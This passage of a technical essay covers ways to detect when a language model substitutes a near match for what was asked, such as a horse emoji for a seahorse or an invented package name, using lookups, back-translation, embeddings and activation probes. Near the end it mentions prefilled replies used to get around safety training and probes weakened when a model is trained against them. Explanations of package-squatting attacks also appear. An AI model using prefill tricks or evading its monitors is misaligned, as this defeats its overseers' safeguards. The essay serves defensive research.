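| Best of four samples | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Training against the parser | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Training and sampling combined | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The sentences stayed about as fluent as before. But the gains are probably overstated, because the same parser chose the sentences and scored them, and a model can learn to produce wrong sentences that the parser happens to parse as correct. Alberti and colleagues therefore asked people which triples each sentence expressed. By this measure, both methods raised $F_1$ only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80, and the one statistically significant gain was in recall, from 0.84 to 0.87 with sampling.

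The sentences that people had written for the dataset scored only 0.84. The sentence about Nie Haisheng shows one reason. It implies a fourth triple, that Nie was born in Hubei, and the parser reported it. If the parser also found the three requested triples, precision would be 3/4 and $F_1$ would be 0.86, even though the sentence is correct. In another sentence, the writer used "is from" for the birthplace, and the raters did not accept that as the same meaning.

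The parser limits what the check can establish. If it misses a triple, the program may fail to detect a wrong statement in the text. Alberti and colleagues point out that a parser that found every triple could guarantee that the text adds no unwanted meaning, even if it sometimes reported triples that the text didn't express. Their parser fell far short of this, and they doubt that triples can represent the meaning of unrestricted text at all.

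A triple could represent a message that contains a seahorse emoji, because the format uses words rather than the emoji itself. However, the parser should receive the emitted emoji without the introduction "Here is the seahorse emoji:", or it could copy "seahorse" from the introduction.

### Round trips through ordinary language

Back-translation needs no formal representation. A model translates a German text into English, a model translates the English back into German, and a program compares the two German versions. If the first step mistranslates *Gift* ("poison") as "present", the second will probably produce *Geschenk*, and the mismatch reveals the error. The same model can do both steps if it doesn't see the original during the second. Otherwise, it could misread *Gift* again.

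Back-translation can also reveal that the target language has no exact word. For example, the French *dépaysement* means the feeling of being in unfamiliar surroundings. If a translator settles for "disorientation", translating it back will probably give *désorientation* instead of *dépaysement*. This check doesn't require anyone to list the words that English lacks, which is also the main attraction of Spicker's proposal.

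Translating the output back also flags harmless losses. French distinguishes a *fleuve*, which flows into the sea, from a *rivière*, but English uses "river" for both. A *fleuve* translated as "river" may well come back as *rivière*, although few readers of the translation would miss the distinction. The check can also miss a real failure, because a model that leaves the German word *Gift* ("poison") untranslated gets *Gift* back and passes.

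Programmers can do a similar round trip with code. One model describes a function in words, another writes a function from the description, and a program runs both functions on the same inputs. This works better than comparing the text of the functions, because two functions can look different and do the same thing. But whether the test catches a difference depends on the inputs. If the original rounds numbers down and the new version rounds to the nearest whole number, a test that uses only whole numbers will pass.

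To convert an emoji back into a meaning, the program shows it to a second model, without the rest of the conversation, and asks for its name. The program then has to decide whether "horse" is close enough to the intended meaning, "seahorse". Every check that converts output back into ordinary language ends with a comparison like this.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

The comparison that takes the least compute uses sentence embeddings. A model turns each text into a vector, and a program accepts the pair if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. This works well for finding texts on the same topic but badly for detecting substitutions, because a near substitute is on the same topic by definition.

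In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check of this kind in a working system of AI agents. The check was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, and it raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. Their similarities ranged from 0.83 to almost 1. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", for example, gave a similarity of 0.96.

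A lower tolerance would not have helped much, because many of the altered instructions scored higher than faithful rewrites. Frias measured this with the AUC, on a first set of examples and on a second set written separately:

| Change to the instruction | AUC, first set | AUC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| An obligation weakened, such as "must" to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| A different quantity or unit | 0.16 | 0.07 |
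| A negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| A deleted condition | 0.48 | 0.47 |

A value near zero, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, means the altered instruction nearly always looked more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

This happened because the embeddings mostly tracked word overlap, the share of distinct words that two sentences have in common. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" have opposite meanings but share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. A faithful rewrite of the first, "Do not give participants the trial medicine," shares only one of ten, an overlap of 0.1. In Frias's examples, the average overlap was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

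Some embedding models did contain the information needed to tell reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same overlap, the best two models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. But the best threshold differed for close and distant wording, so no single threshold worked well. At five thresholds that Frias found in existing software and vendors' advice, median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and never exceeded 0.70. The sets had only ten pairs for each condition and came from a single project, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

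Embedding models often miss differences between numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the question's vector should be closer to the vector for a 20 percent stake than to the vector for a 5 percent stake. The models were right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. They did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62 percent, and no better than chance on four-digit numbers. This task is harder than checking whether a requested 20 percent came out as 5 percent, because the model also has to represent what "over" means. Still, the results give little reason to trust an embedding to catch a wrong dose or price.

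Neither study tested neighbouring species, but the problem with wording should apply to them too. "Put this seahorse on her card" and "Put this horse on her card" share five of seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71, almost the same as for Frias's reversals. Comparing only the animal names removes the shared words, but the threshold would then have to reject "horse" and accept "hippocampus", the scientific name of the seahorse genus, which looks nothing like "seahorse".

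An entailment model is more suitable in principle. It estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A program should run it in both directions, because "an emoji of a seahorse" implies "an emoji of a sea animal" but not the reverse, and a check in one direction could accept the vaguer expression. The one entailment model in Frias's audit had an AUC of 0.83 on the first set and 0.53 on the second. The second figure is uncertain (95 percent interval 0.36 to 0.71), and a stronger model might do better. Still, the drop is a good reason to test any such check on examples written by someone other than its developer. Frias suggests having a judge compare each pair directly, and relying on it only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch.

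### Reading the name of an emoji

A program can identify an emoji without using a model because each emoji has an official name. The Unicode Consortium publishes a file of all emoji, and EmojiFYI's *emoji-test.txt* describes each line's contents: the code or sequence of codes, a status, the version that introduced the emoji, and a short name. A program can find the emoji in a reply, read its name from the file and compare that with the request. If the user asked for a seahorse and the name is "horse face" or "unicorn", the program detects the substitution regardless of the model's confidence.

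The same lookup would have exposed Kimi K2's joined horse face and the hippopotamus code that gpt-oss-20b gave for a seahorse.

The Unicode file is close to the vocabulary metadata that Spicker wants models to query before they answer. Spicker has in mind a list of the tokens a model can emit, but a model can write some emoji in bytes, and checking that list would wrongly suggest it can't write them. The Unicode file doesn't have this problem. Before the model writes, a program can search the file for "seahorse", find nothing, and tell the model so. Afterward, the program can look up whatever emoji the model wrote.

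Comparing names can still produce errors. A program that only checks whether the emoji's name occurs somewhere in the request will accept a horse emoji when the user asked for a seahorse, because "seahorse" contains "horse". One that requires an identical name will reject "horse face" when the user asked for a horse. Unicode also publishes keywords for each emoji, but these are too loose for this check. A draft chart from the Unicode Consortium lists "cucumber" as a keyword for the new pickle emoji, so a program that accepted any keyword would accept a pickle when the user asked for a cucumber.

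Unicode has separate emoji for some closely related things. Emojipedia's *What's New On World Emoji Day 2026* (2026) distinguishes the pickle from the cucumber, the monarch butterfly from the general butterfly, and the meteor from the comet. Until September 2026, the cucumber was a reasonable approximation for a user who wanted a pickle. Now that there is a pickle emoji, replying with the cucumber is an avoidable error.

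The program therefore needs a current list. According to EmojiTerra's *Emoji 18.0*, the new release came out on September 16, 2026. A program that still uses the version 17.0 tables would wrongly report that there is no pickle emoji. Draft lists are also risky, because a code can move from one emoji to another. Daniel had earlier listed the code 1FADD for the apple core, which Unicode's emoji group recommended dropping, and the draft chart gives that code to the pickle. If the pickle kept it, a program built on the earlier list would read a correct pickle as an apple core.

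### Invented software packages

Software developers have a much more serious reason to look names up. Programs rely on packages, pieces of existing code that developers install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes write code that uses packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malicious code, and the next developer who uses the model's code will install it.

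Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happens by having 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and comparing the package names with lists from the registries. On average, 5.2 percent of the names from commercial models and 21.7 percent of those from open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all, and most were not misspellings of real names. Among the invented Python names, about 13 percent were within two edits of a real one (an edit adds, removes or changes one character), and nearly half were at least six edits away.

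In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account of the study, Spracklen and colleagues report that about 45 percent of the invented package names came back every time they repeated the prompt. A check for disagreement between samples would miss these names, but a registry lookup would catch them. When asked, some models could recognise their own invented names with about 80 percent accuracy, which is still much less reliable than looking the names up.

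In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 replies, the models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did no worse than the others.

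All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one edit away from a real package. That is a much higher share of near misses than in the earlier study, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a name that five models invent independently is more likely to resemble something real in their training data than a name that only one model invents. The registries also contain so many packages that many names are close to a real one by chance. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names were within two edits of a registered package, and concluded that this wider measure is not very informative.

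Other measurements give very different rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that 24.7 percent of their Python package names were invented. Giving the models relevant documents to consult reduced this to 11.5 percent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found almost no invented names when six models worked on realistic programming tasks. So the rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt, although the lookup works the same way in every case.

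Looking up names can still produce errors, as Churilov's corrections show. Earlier versions of the study used package lists from 2025 and counted some correct code as wrong. The final version queried each of the two registries directly with two methods, and counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. This and other corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

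The largest correction concerned packages that are installed under one name and imported under another. Developers install scikit-image, for example, but import it as "skimage". A program that looks up the "skimage" in "import skimage" as a package name raises a false alarm, because the code is correct. The same word after an install command is a real mistake, so the program has to distinguish import names from package names.

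### Names that exist and are still wrong

A program that only checks whether an emoji exists will accept a horse in place of a seahorse. The same problem occurs with package names. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier checked the package names in coding models' output and raised 179 flags, some for the same name. Half of the flags were for names that exist on PyPI, including "skimage" and "pil", where the intended packages were probably scikit-image and Pillow. The classifier flagged these packages based on their registry information, so some may be harmless, but a developer who installs one doesn't get the intended package.

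A name can also become real after a model invents it. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado registered "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept suggesting by mistake. People downloaded the harmless package 30,000 times in three months. Such registrations seem to be rare. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. However, at least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

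Once an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented, looking up the name succeeds. Spracklen and colleagues therefore call it a dangerous misconception that checking names against a list can fully prevent these attacks. A safer check would also compare the package's description, age and publisher with what the user needs, but an attacker can still write a convincing description.

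Matching the request is not enough either. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* used prompts meant to provoke invented names, such as one asking for clustering with "a library called pyzenith". If there is no such library, code that imports pyzenith still matches the request, and the error can be found only by looking the name up in the registry. A full check therefore has to establish both that the thing exists and that it is what the user needs.

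Some developers do the lookup while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names during decoding, aiming to eliminate invented ones. This timing makes sense because, as Spracklen told Communications of the ACM, a model may choose tokens that leave it with no way to complete a valid package name. Similarly, a model that has written the first three bytes of an animal emoji cannot complete a seahorse, because no seahorse emoji exists.

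But a filter that allows only registered names can cause the substitution it was meant to prevent. If the model starts to write "pyzenith" and the filter blocks it, the model may finish with the name of another package that begins with "py". That name passes the existence check and the wrong package installs without an error, whereas an invented name would have failed at installation.

### What activations would add to a lookup

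Where a good registry exists and the request names a particular thing, a check on activations would add very little. Looking up the output in the registry shows exactly what an emoji is called or whether a package exists. The lookup needs no training and no access to the model, and it catches errors caused by the model's false beliefs, which a check against the model's intention would miss.

The registry covers only the output side of the comparison. If a user asks for "the animal whose males carry the young in a pouch", something still has to work out that this means a seahorse. A second model can do that from the prompt alone. It might make a mistake, but using it is still simpler than reading the first model's activations.

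Activations could contribute more when the user leaves the choice open. Suppose someone asks for a cheerful birthday message and the model decides to end it with a seahorse. The program finds a horse emoji and reads its name correctly, but the request contains no animal to compare it with. Only the model's internal state could show that the horse was a substitute. Such a mistake hardly matters in a birthday message, but it might matter if the user describes a task without naming any software and the model confuses two real packages. Even then, the obvious first check would be to compare the package's description with the task.

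In other cases, none of the labels on the list fit. If a company's program has to file a privacy complaint under "billing", "delivery" or "returns" and picks "billing", a lookup confirms only that "billing" is an approved label. An entailment model, or another model acting as judge, could check whether the complaint is about billing, again using only the complaint and the label.

Most of what people write has no registry of meanings to check it against. A dictionary lists "indemnity" and "insurance" and explains the difference, but it can't be used to determine which term is right for a particular sentence in a contract. If the model is translating or summarising, the program can compare the model's text with the source, and converting the output back into a meaning may catch a wrong term. If the model is drafting a new clause from a one-line instruction, there is no source, and the instruction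 is too vague to settle the choice between two related terms. The case for an intention check is strongest here, provided that a readout can distinguish "indemnity" from "insurance" in the model's activations.

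## Acting on a mismatch, and what the check would cost

The right response to a mismatch depends on whether an exact expression exists, and the alarm alone doesn't show that.

### Responses to an alarm

The program could discard the flagged text and sample again. If each attempt has a probability $q$ of containing the exact expression, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts contains it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

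If the user wants a dolphin emoji and the model writes one in 20 percent of samples, five attempts will include at least one dolphin 67 percent of the time. For a seahorse emoji, the chance of success per sample, $q$, is zero, so retrying never produces one.

In that case, resampling until the check passes is worse than useless, because it can give the user a substitute that the check has wrongly approved. If the check misses 10 percent of substitutes at random, the chance that at least one gets through within ten attempts is 65 percent.

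How far back the program goes also matters. If it redraws only the last byte of the emoji, it will produce another wrong animal or a broken character. If it also discards the lead-in "Here is the seahorse emoji:", the model can write that no such emoji exists.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which discarding attempts did work. SingProbe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to score its text for harmful content and invented facts as the model writes. The researchers took 16 unfinished replies, sampled 24 short continuations of each, and had the model carry on from each continuation. About 76 percent of the resulting replies were unsafe. Dropping the half of the continuations with the highest scores reduced this to 53 percent. However, the researchers had picked these 16 replies because the model sometimes continued them safely, so there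 were better attempts to select. When the model is asked for an emoji that doesn't exist, there is a better attempt to select only if the model sometimes writes that there is no such emoji.

A program that answers every alarm with "there is no such emoji" will sometimes be wrong. For example, an older model might intend the new pickle emoji but write a cucumber. The program should first look the expression up in a list, if one exists.

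Without a list, the program can decline to answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using their detector of invented names. When any token's score passed a threshold, the program stopped Llama 3.3 70B and gave a reply such as "I don't know". Without the check, the model attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical.

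If the alarm is false, marking the output as approximate does less damage. A correct horse emoji with the note "closest available" is odd, but the user still gets the right emoji. In a contract, though, a similar note could lead a lawyer to change a correct term. A program that accepts only one label from a fixed list has nowhere to put a note, so its developer would have to add an option such as "none of these".

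The program can also pass the flagged text to another model, preferably a stronger one. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, had one model check each sentence of an answer and another rewrite the sentences that failed. Llama 3.1 8B, answering ambiguous factual questions from memory, had an accuracy score of 23.7 out of 100. With Mistral 7B as the checker, the score after rewriting depended on the rewriter:

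| Model that rewrites | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 |

When Llama did both the checking and the rewriting, the score fell slightly, to 23.3. Ko and colleagues conclude that the rewriter has to be large but the checker doesn't. Their evidence about the checker is weak, because the only two checkers they compared were about the same size.

Rewriting can also make good answers worse. GPT-4o's answers scored 34.8 before the process and 29.4 after it, with GPT-4o as the rewriter. Using a strong model therefore does not prevent unnecessary rewriting from making answers worse.

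*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that can correct or retract a doubtful statement. One pair of probes finds invented names while the model writes, and another pair grades the proposed correction or retraction. A substitution check could also choose between correction and retraction, correcting the cucumber to a pickle and retracting the seahorse.

### Checking tokens, phrases or whole answers

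A check after every token can stop an error before the model builds on it, but it can't reliably judge a name or emoji that is only partly written. A check at the end of each phrase avoids that problem.

A check on the whole answer can also account for later corrections. When Mistral Small output a unicorn emoji and then wrote that it was a unicorn, a phrase check would have flagged an error that the model was about to correct. However, chat programs usually display text as the model writes it. They can hold back one emoji for a moment without the user noticing, but checking the whole answer means delaying the entire reply or retracting text the user has already read.

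Ko and colleagues' method, Streaming-VR, checks an answer during generation and rewrites only the sentences that fail. Compared with rewriting the entire answer whenever any sentence fails, it needed on average 39.8 percent fewer rewritten tokens on one set of questions and 31.5 percent fewer on another, and the answers were about equally good. With Llama as the rewriter, correcting an answer took 3.07 seconds instead of 5.98. The checker read the same number of tokens either way.

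The experiment doesn't show whether an early correction prevents later errors. The researchers split finished answers into sentences and checked those in order, so the answering model never continued from a corrected sentence. Errors did often persist. Among Llama's answers with at least one false sentence, 26.3 percent in one set and 48.9 percent in the other were false from the first error to the end. These figures seem to include answers whose only false sentence is the last one, which would overstate how often errors persist.

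The seahorse loop is a clearer case for an early check, because each wrong emoji leads to another attempt. A program that interrupted the model after the first unicorn emoji could prevent the loop.

A detector may not need to see much of an answer to detect factual errors. *DRIFT* (2026) tested one on unfinished answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and the detector's AUC was only 4.9 points higher on the complete text than on the first 5 percent. As with LiLaVe, the early signal may mostly reflect how hard the question is. That would not help detect a substitution, because a check can't compare the substitute with the intention until the model has written it.

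### Reopening a position in a diffusion model

A model that writes from left to right can change an earlier word only by discarding everything after it. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masks, special tokens that stand for unknown text, and fills in several at each step. A program can turn a filled position back into a mask and let the model fill it again, which researchers call remasking. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) points out that basic masked diffusion models have no explicit self-correction mechanism, so developers have to add one.

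*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) compares remasking with the correction method built into LLaDA2.1-mini, a diffusion model with 16 billion parameters. The built-in method replaces a token only if the model gives a different token a probability above 50 percent. In the sentence "He felt very purple", the model gives "purple" a probability of 0.002 percent, but "sad" only 12 percent and "happy" 11 percent. No replacement exceeds 50 percent, so "purple" stays. Remasking requires only that the current token has a low probability. A program that handles missing expressions must also be able to reject a token before it has a better one.

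Removing a wrong word can also improve the model's predictions elsewhere. Yao gave the model the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the [M] Tower", where [M] is a mask, and varied the word at [X]. With "France" at [X], the model gave "Eiffel" a probability of 97 percent. With a second mask at [X], "Eiffel" still got 82 percent, but with "Japan", the model gave "Tokyo" 91 percent. In the seahorse case, the misleading words are in the lead-in, "Here is the seahorse emoji:". If the program reopens only the emoji, the lead-in still prompts the model to produce one. If it reopens the whole sentence, the model can replace it with a denial that the emoji exists and keep the text that follows.

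LLaDA2.1 can do this only within the current block. It writes in blocks of 32 tokens and freezes each block when it is finished, so it can't change a lead-in in an earlier block.

Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, tested remasking on 17 benchmarks with one fixed setting. Remasking beat the built-in method on 15 of them, but by more than two points on only two. The model had to run 2.0 to 3.1 times as often. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 91.2 percent and the average time per answer from 0.92 to 1.99 seconds. Two models without any training in correction showed no clear improvement with remasking.

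The size of the gain depends heavily on the experimental setup. On a set of Chinese primary-school problems, *Targeted Remasking* reports that accuracy rose from 82.3 to 88.3 percent, while *Remask, Don't Replace* reports a gain of 0.1 points from a baseline of 92.3 percent. On a programming benchmark, accuracy fell by 3 points in one study and rose by 3.7 in the other.

The errors behind the larger gain are still relevant because most were output errors. In 155 of the 194 wrong answers, the model's working contained the right result but the final answer was garbled, for example 188 instead of 18. Remasking repaired 92 of these. The model had the tokens to write the right number in each case, whereas it has none for a seahorse emoji.

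After a token is remasked, the model usually writes the same one again. In one setting on the grade-school problems, only 1.2 percent of the remasked positions received a different token. A model that has just written a horse emoji would probably write it again if nothing else changed. Yao remasks each position at most three times to prevent endless repetition. A program could look the expression up when a position reaches that limit.

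A program that looks for improbable tokens would miss a probable substitute. It could instead use PRISM, which *NAVIRA* (2026) describes. PRISM trains an extra part of the model to score how well each token fits its context. Researchers could train a similar part on deliberate substitutions, but it would need to detect a substitute such as "horse" even when that word fits the sentence.

### How many alarms are real

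Substitutions are probably rare in ordinary text, and this limits what any detector can do. If a share $\pi$ of the checked items are substitutions, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other items, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a substitution, and that the detector catches 90 percent of substitutions and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. Now suppose the same detector checks only selected phrases, of which one in 50 is a substitution. These rates are invented, but they show how much the choice of text matters:

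| Items checked | Substitutions | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tokens | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 selected phrases | 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |

The token check would raise about ten false alarms in a 1,000-token reply, and a real alarm about once in eleven such replies. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 tokens.

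The 1 percent in the second row applies to whole phrases. If the program instead flags a five-token phrase whenever any token's score is too high, and each token has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the phrase has a 4.9 percent chance of one. Only 27 percent of the alarms would be real. The same rule would flag almost every 1,000-token reply.

The hypothetical detector is also better than those that have been tested. If a substitution detector did only as well on the selected phrases as the stronger probe from Obeso and colleagues did on names (72 percent caught, with a 10 percent false alarm rate), about 13 percent of its alarms would be correct.

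Rare errors cause this problem in existing tests too. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that its $F_1$ score on one dataset is limited, despite a strong AUC, because only 5.6 percent of tokens are hallucinated. One substitution in 10,000 tokens would be 560 times rarer.

Some tasks allow much lower false-alarm rates. On five sets of ordinary questions, SingProbe wrongly flagged only about 0.01 percent of one model's replies as unsafe. But a correct answer to a mathematics problem looks nothing like harmful content. A mismatch check would have to distinguish a correct horse emoji from an identical one produced in place of something else.

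A developer should therefore check the places where a substitution is likely and harmful, such as requested emoji, package names, forced labels and the key terms of a translation. The program can find many of these places from the request or the output's format. It will miss substitutions everywhere else, so the developer needs to measure how many it misses.

A system can also use alarms to choose which phrases get a slower check. In the second row of the table, the detector flags 278 of 10,000 phrases. Checking only those with a lookup or a strong model could remove most of the false alarms, with less than 3 percent of the work of checking every phrase.

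### Access, delay and upkeep

A check on activations has to run where the model runs, so for a closed model it requires the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a second model can read the finished text instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this in 60 to 198 milliseconds per text, far less time than sampling several answers and comparing them. But this check uses the second model's activations, so it can only infer what the first model intended.

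A small classifier adds very little delay for the provider, because the model has already computed the activations it uses. In tests on Ling-3.0-flash with prompts of 8,192 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests, SingProbe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5 percent and the wait for the first token by about 1 to 2 percent. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that its classifiers took 0.15 to 5.62 milliseconds per answer when they processed answers in batches, compared with about 4.3 seconds to write an answer.

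Both figures are for classifiers that output a score. A readout that identifies the intended meaning can take far more computation. A natural language autoencoder generates up to about 500 tokens to describe one vector. Using it on every token could require hundreds of times as much computation as writing the reply, so a developer could practically use it only on a few flagged phrases. The Jacobian lens requires much less computation because it adds only one matrix multiplication and another use of the output layer for each vector.

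SingProbe reads three layers by default. For detecting hallucinations, this gave an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.775 for the last layer alone and 0.799 for eight layers. Reading earlier layers should matter more for detecting substitutions than it does for hallucinations.

Each new model needs its own fitted classifier. Ant Group, for example, released separate versions of SingProbe for 29 open models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also found that further training of an existing model often made its classifier unreliable, though compressing the model's weights did little harm. The activations usually still contained the information, but the old classifier no longer decoded it correctly. Developers would have to test the classifier again to notice this.

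Sometimes the repair needs no labels. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a method that runs the old and new models on the same texts and aligns their activations. In one set of tests, it repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although recovering half of the lost AUC was enough to count as a repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes activations relative to those of reference examples. On the larger of two Qwen models, one version of this method lost at most 1.2 points on average after an update.

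The threshold needs a separate test after an update, as it does when a classifier moves to a new domain. In the example with selected phrases, if the false alarm rate rose from 1 to 2 percent, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 65 to 48 percent.

### Text inserted by someone else

G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to prefills could help defend against people who place text in its reply to get around its safety training. A provider could use a mismatch signal to flag such text for inspection. But G. and Lindsey don't know how the signal behaves when a model's own writing alternates with documents and tool results. Developers also prefill replies for harmless reasons, such as setting the format, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of an attack.

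Checks on activations can become less reliable when someone trains or attacks a model against them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents this for training against a fixed probe.
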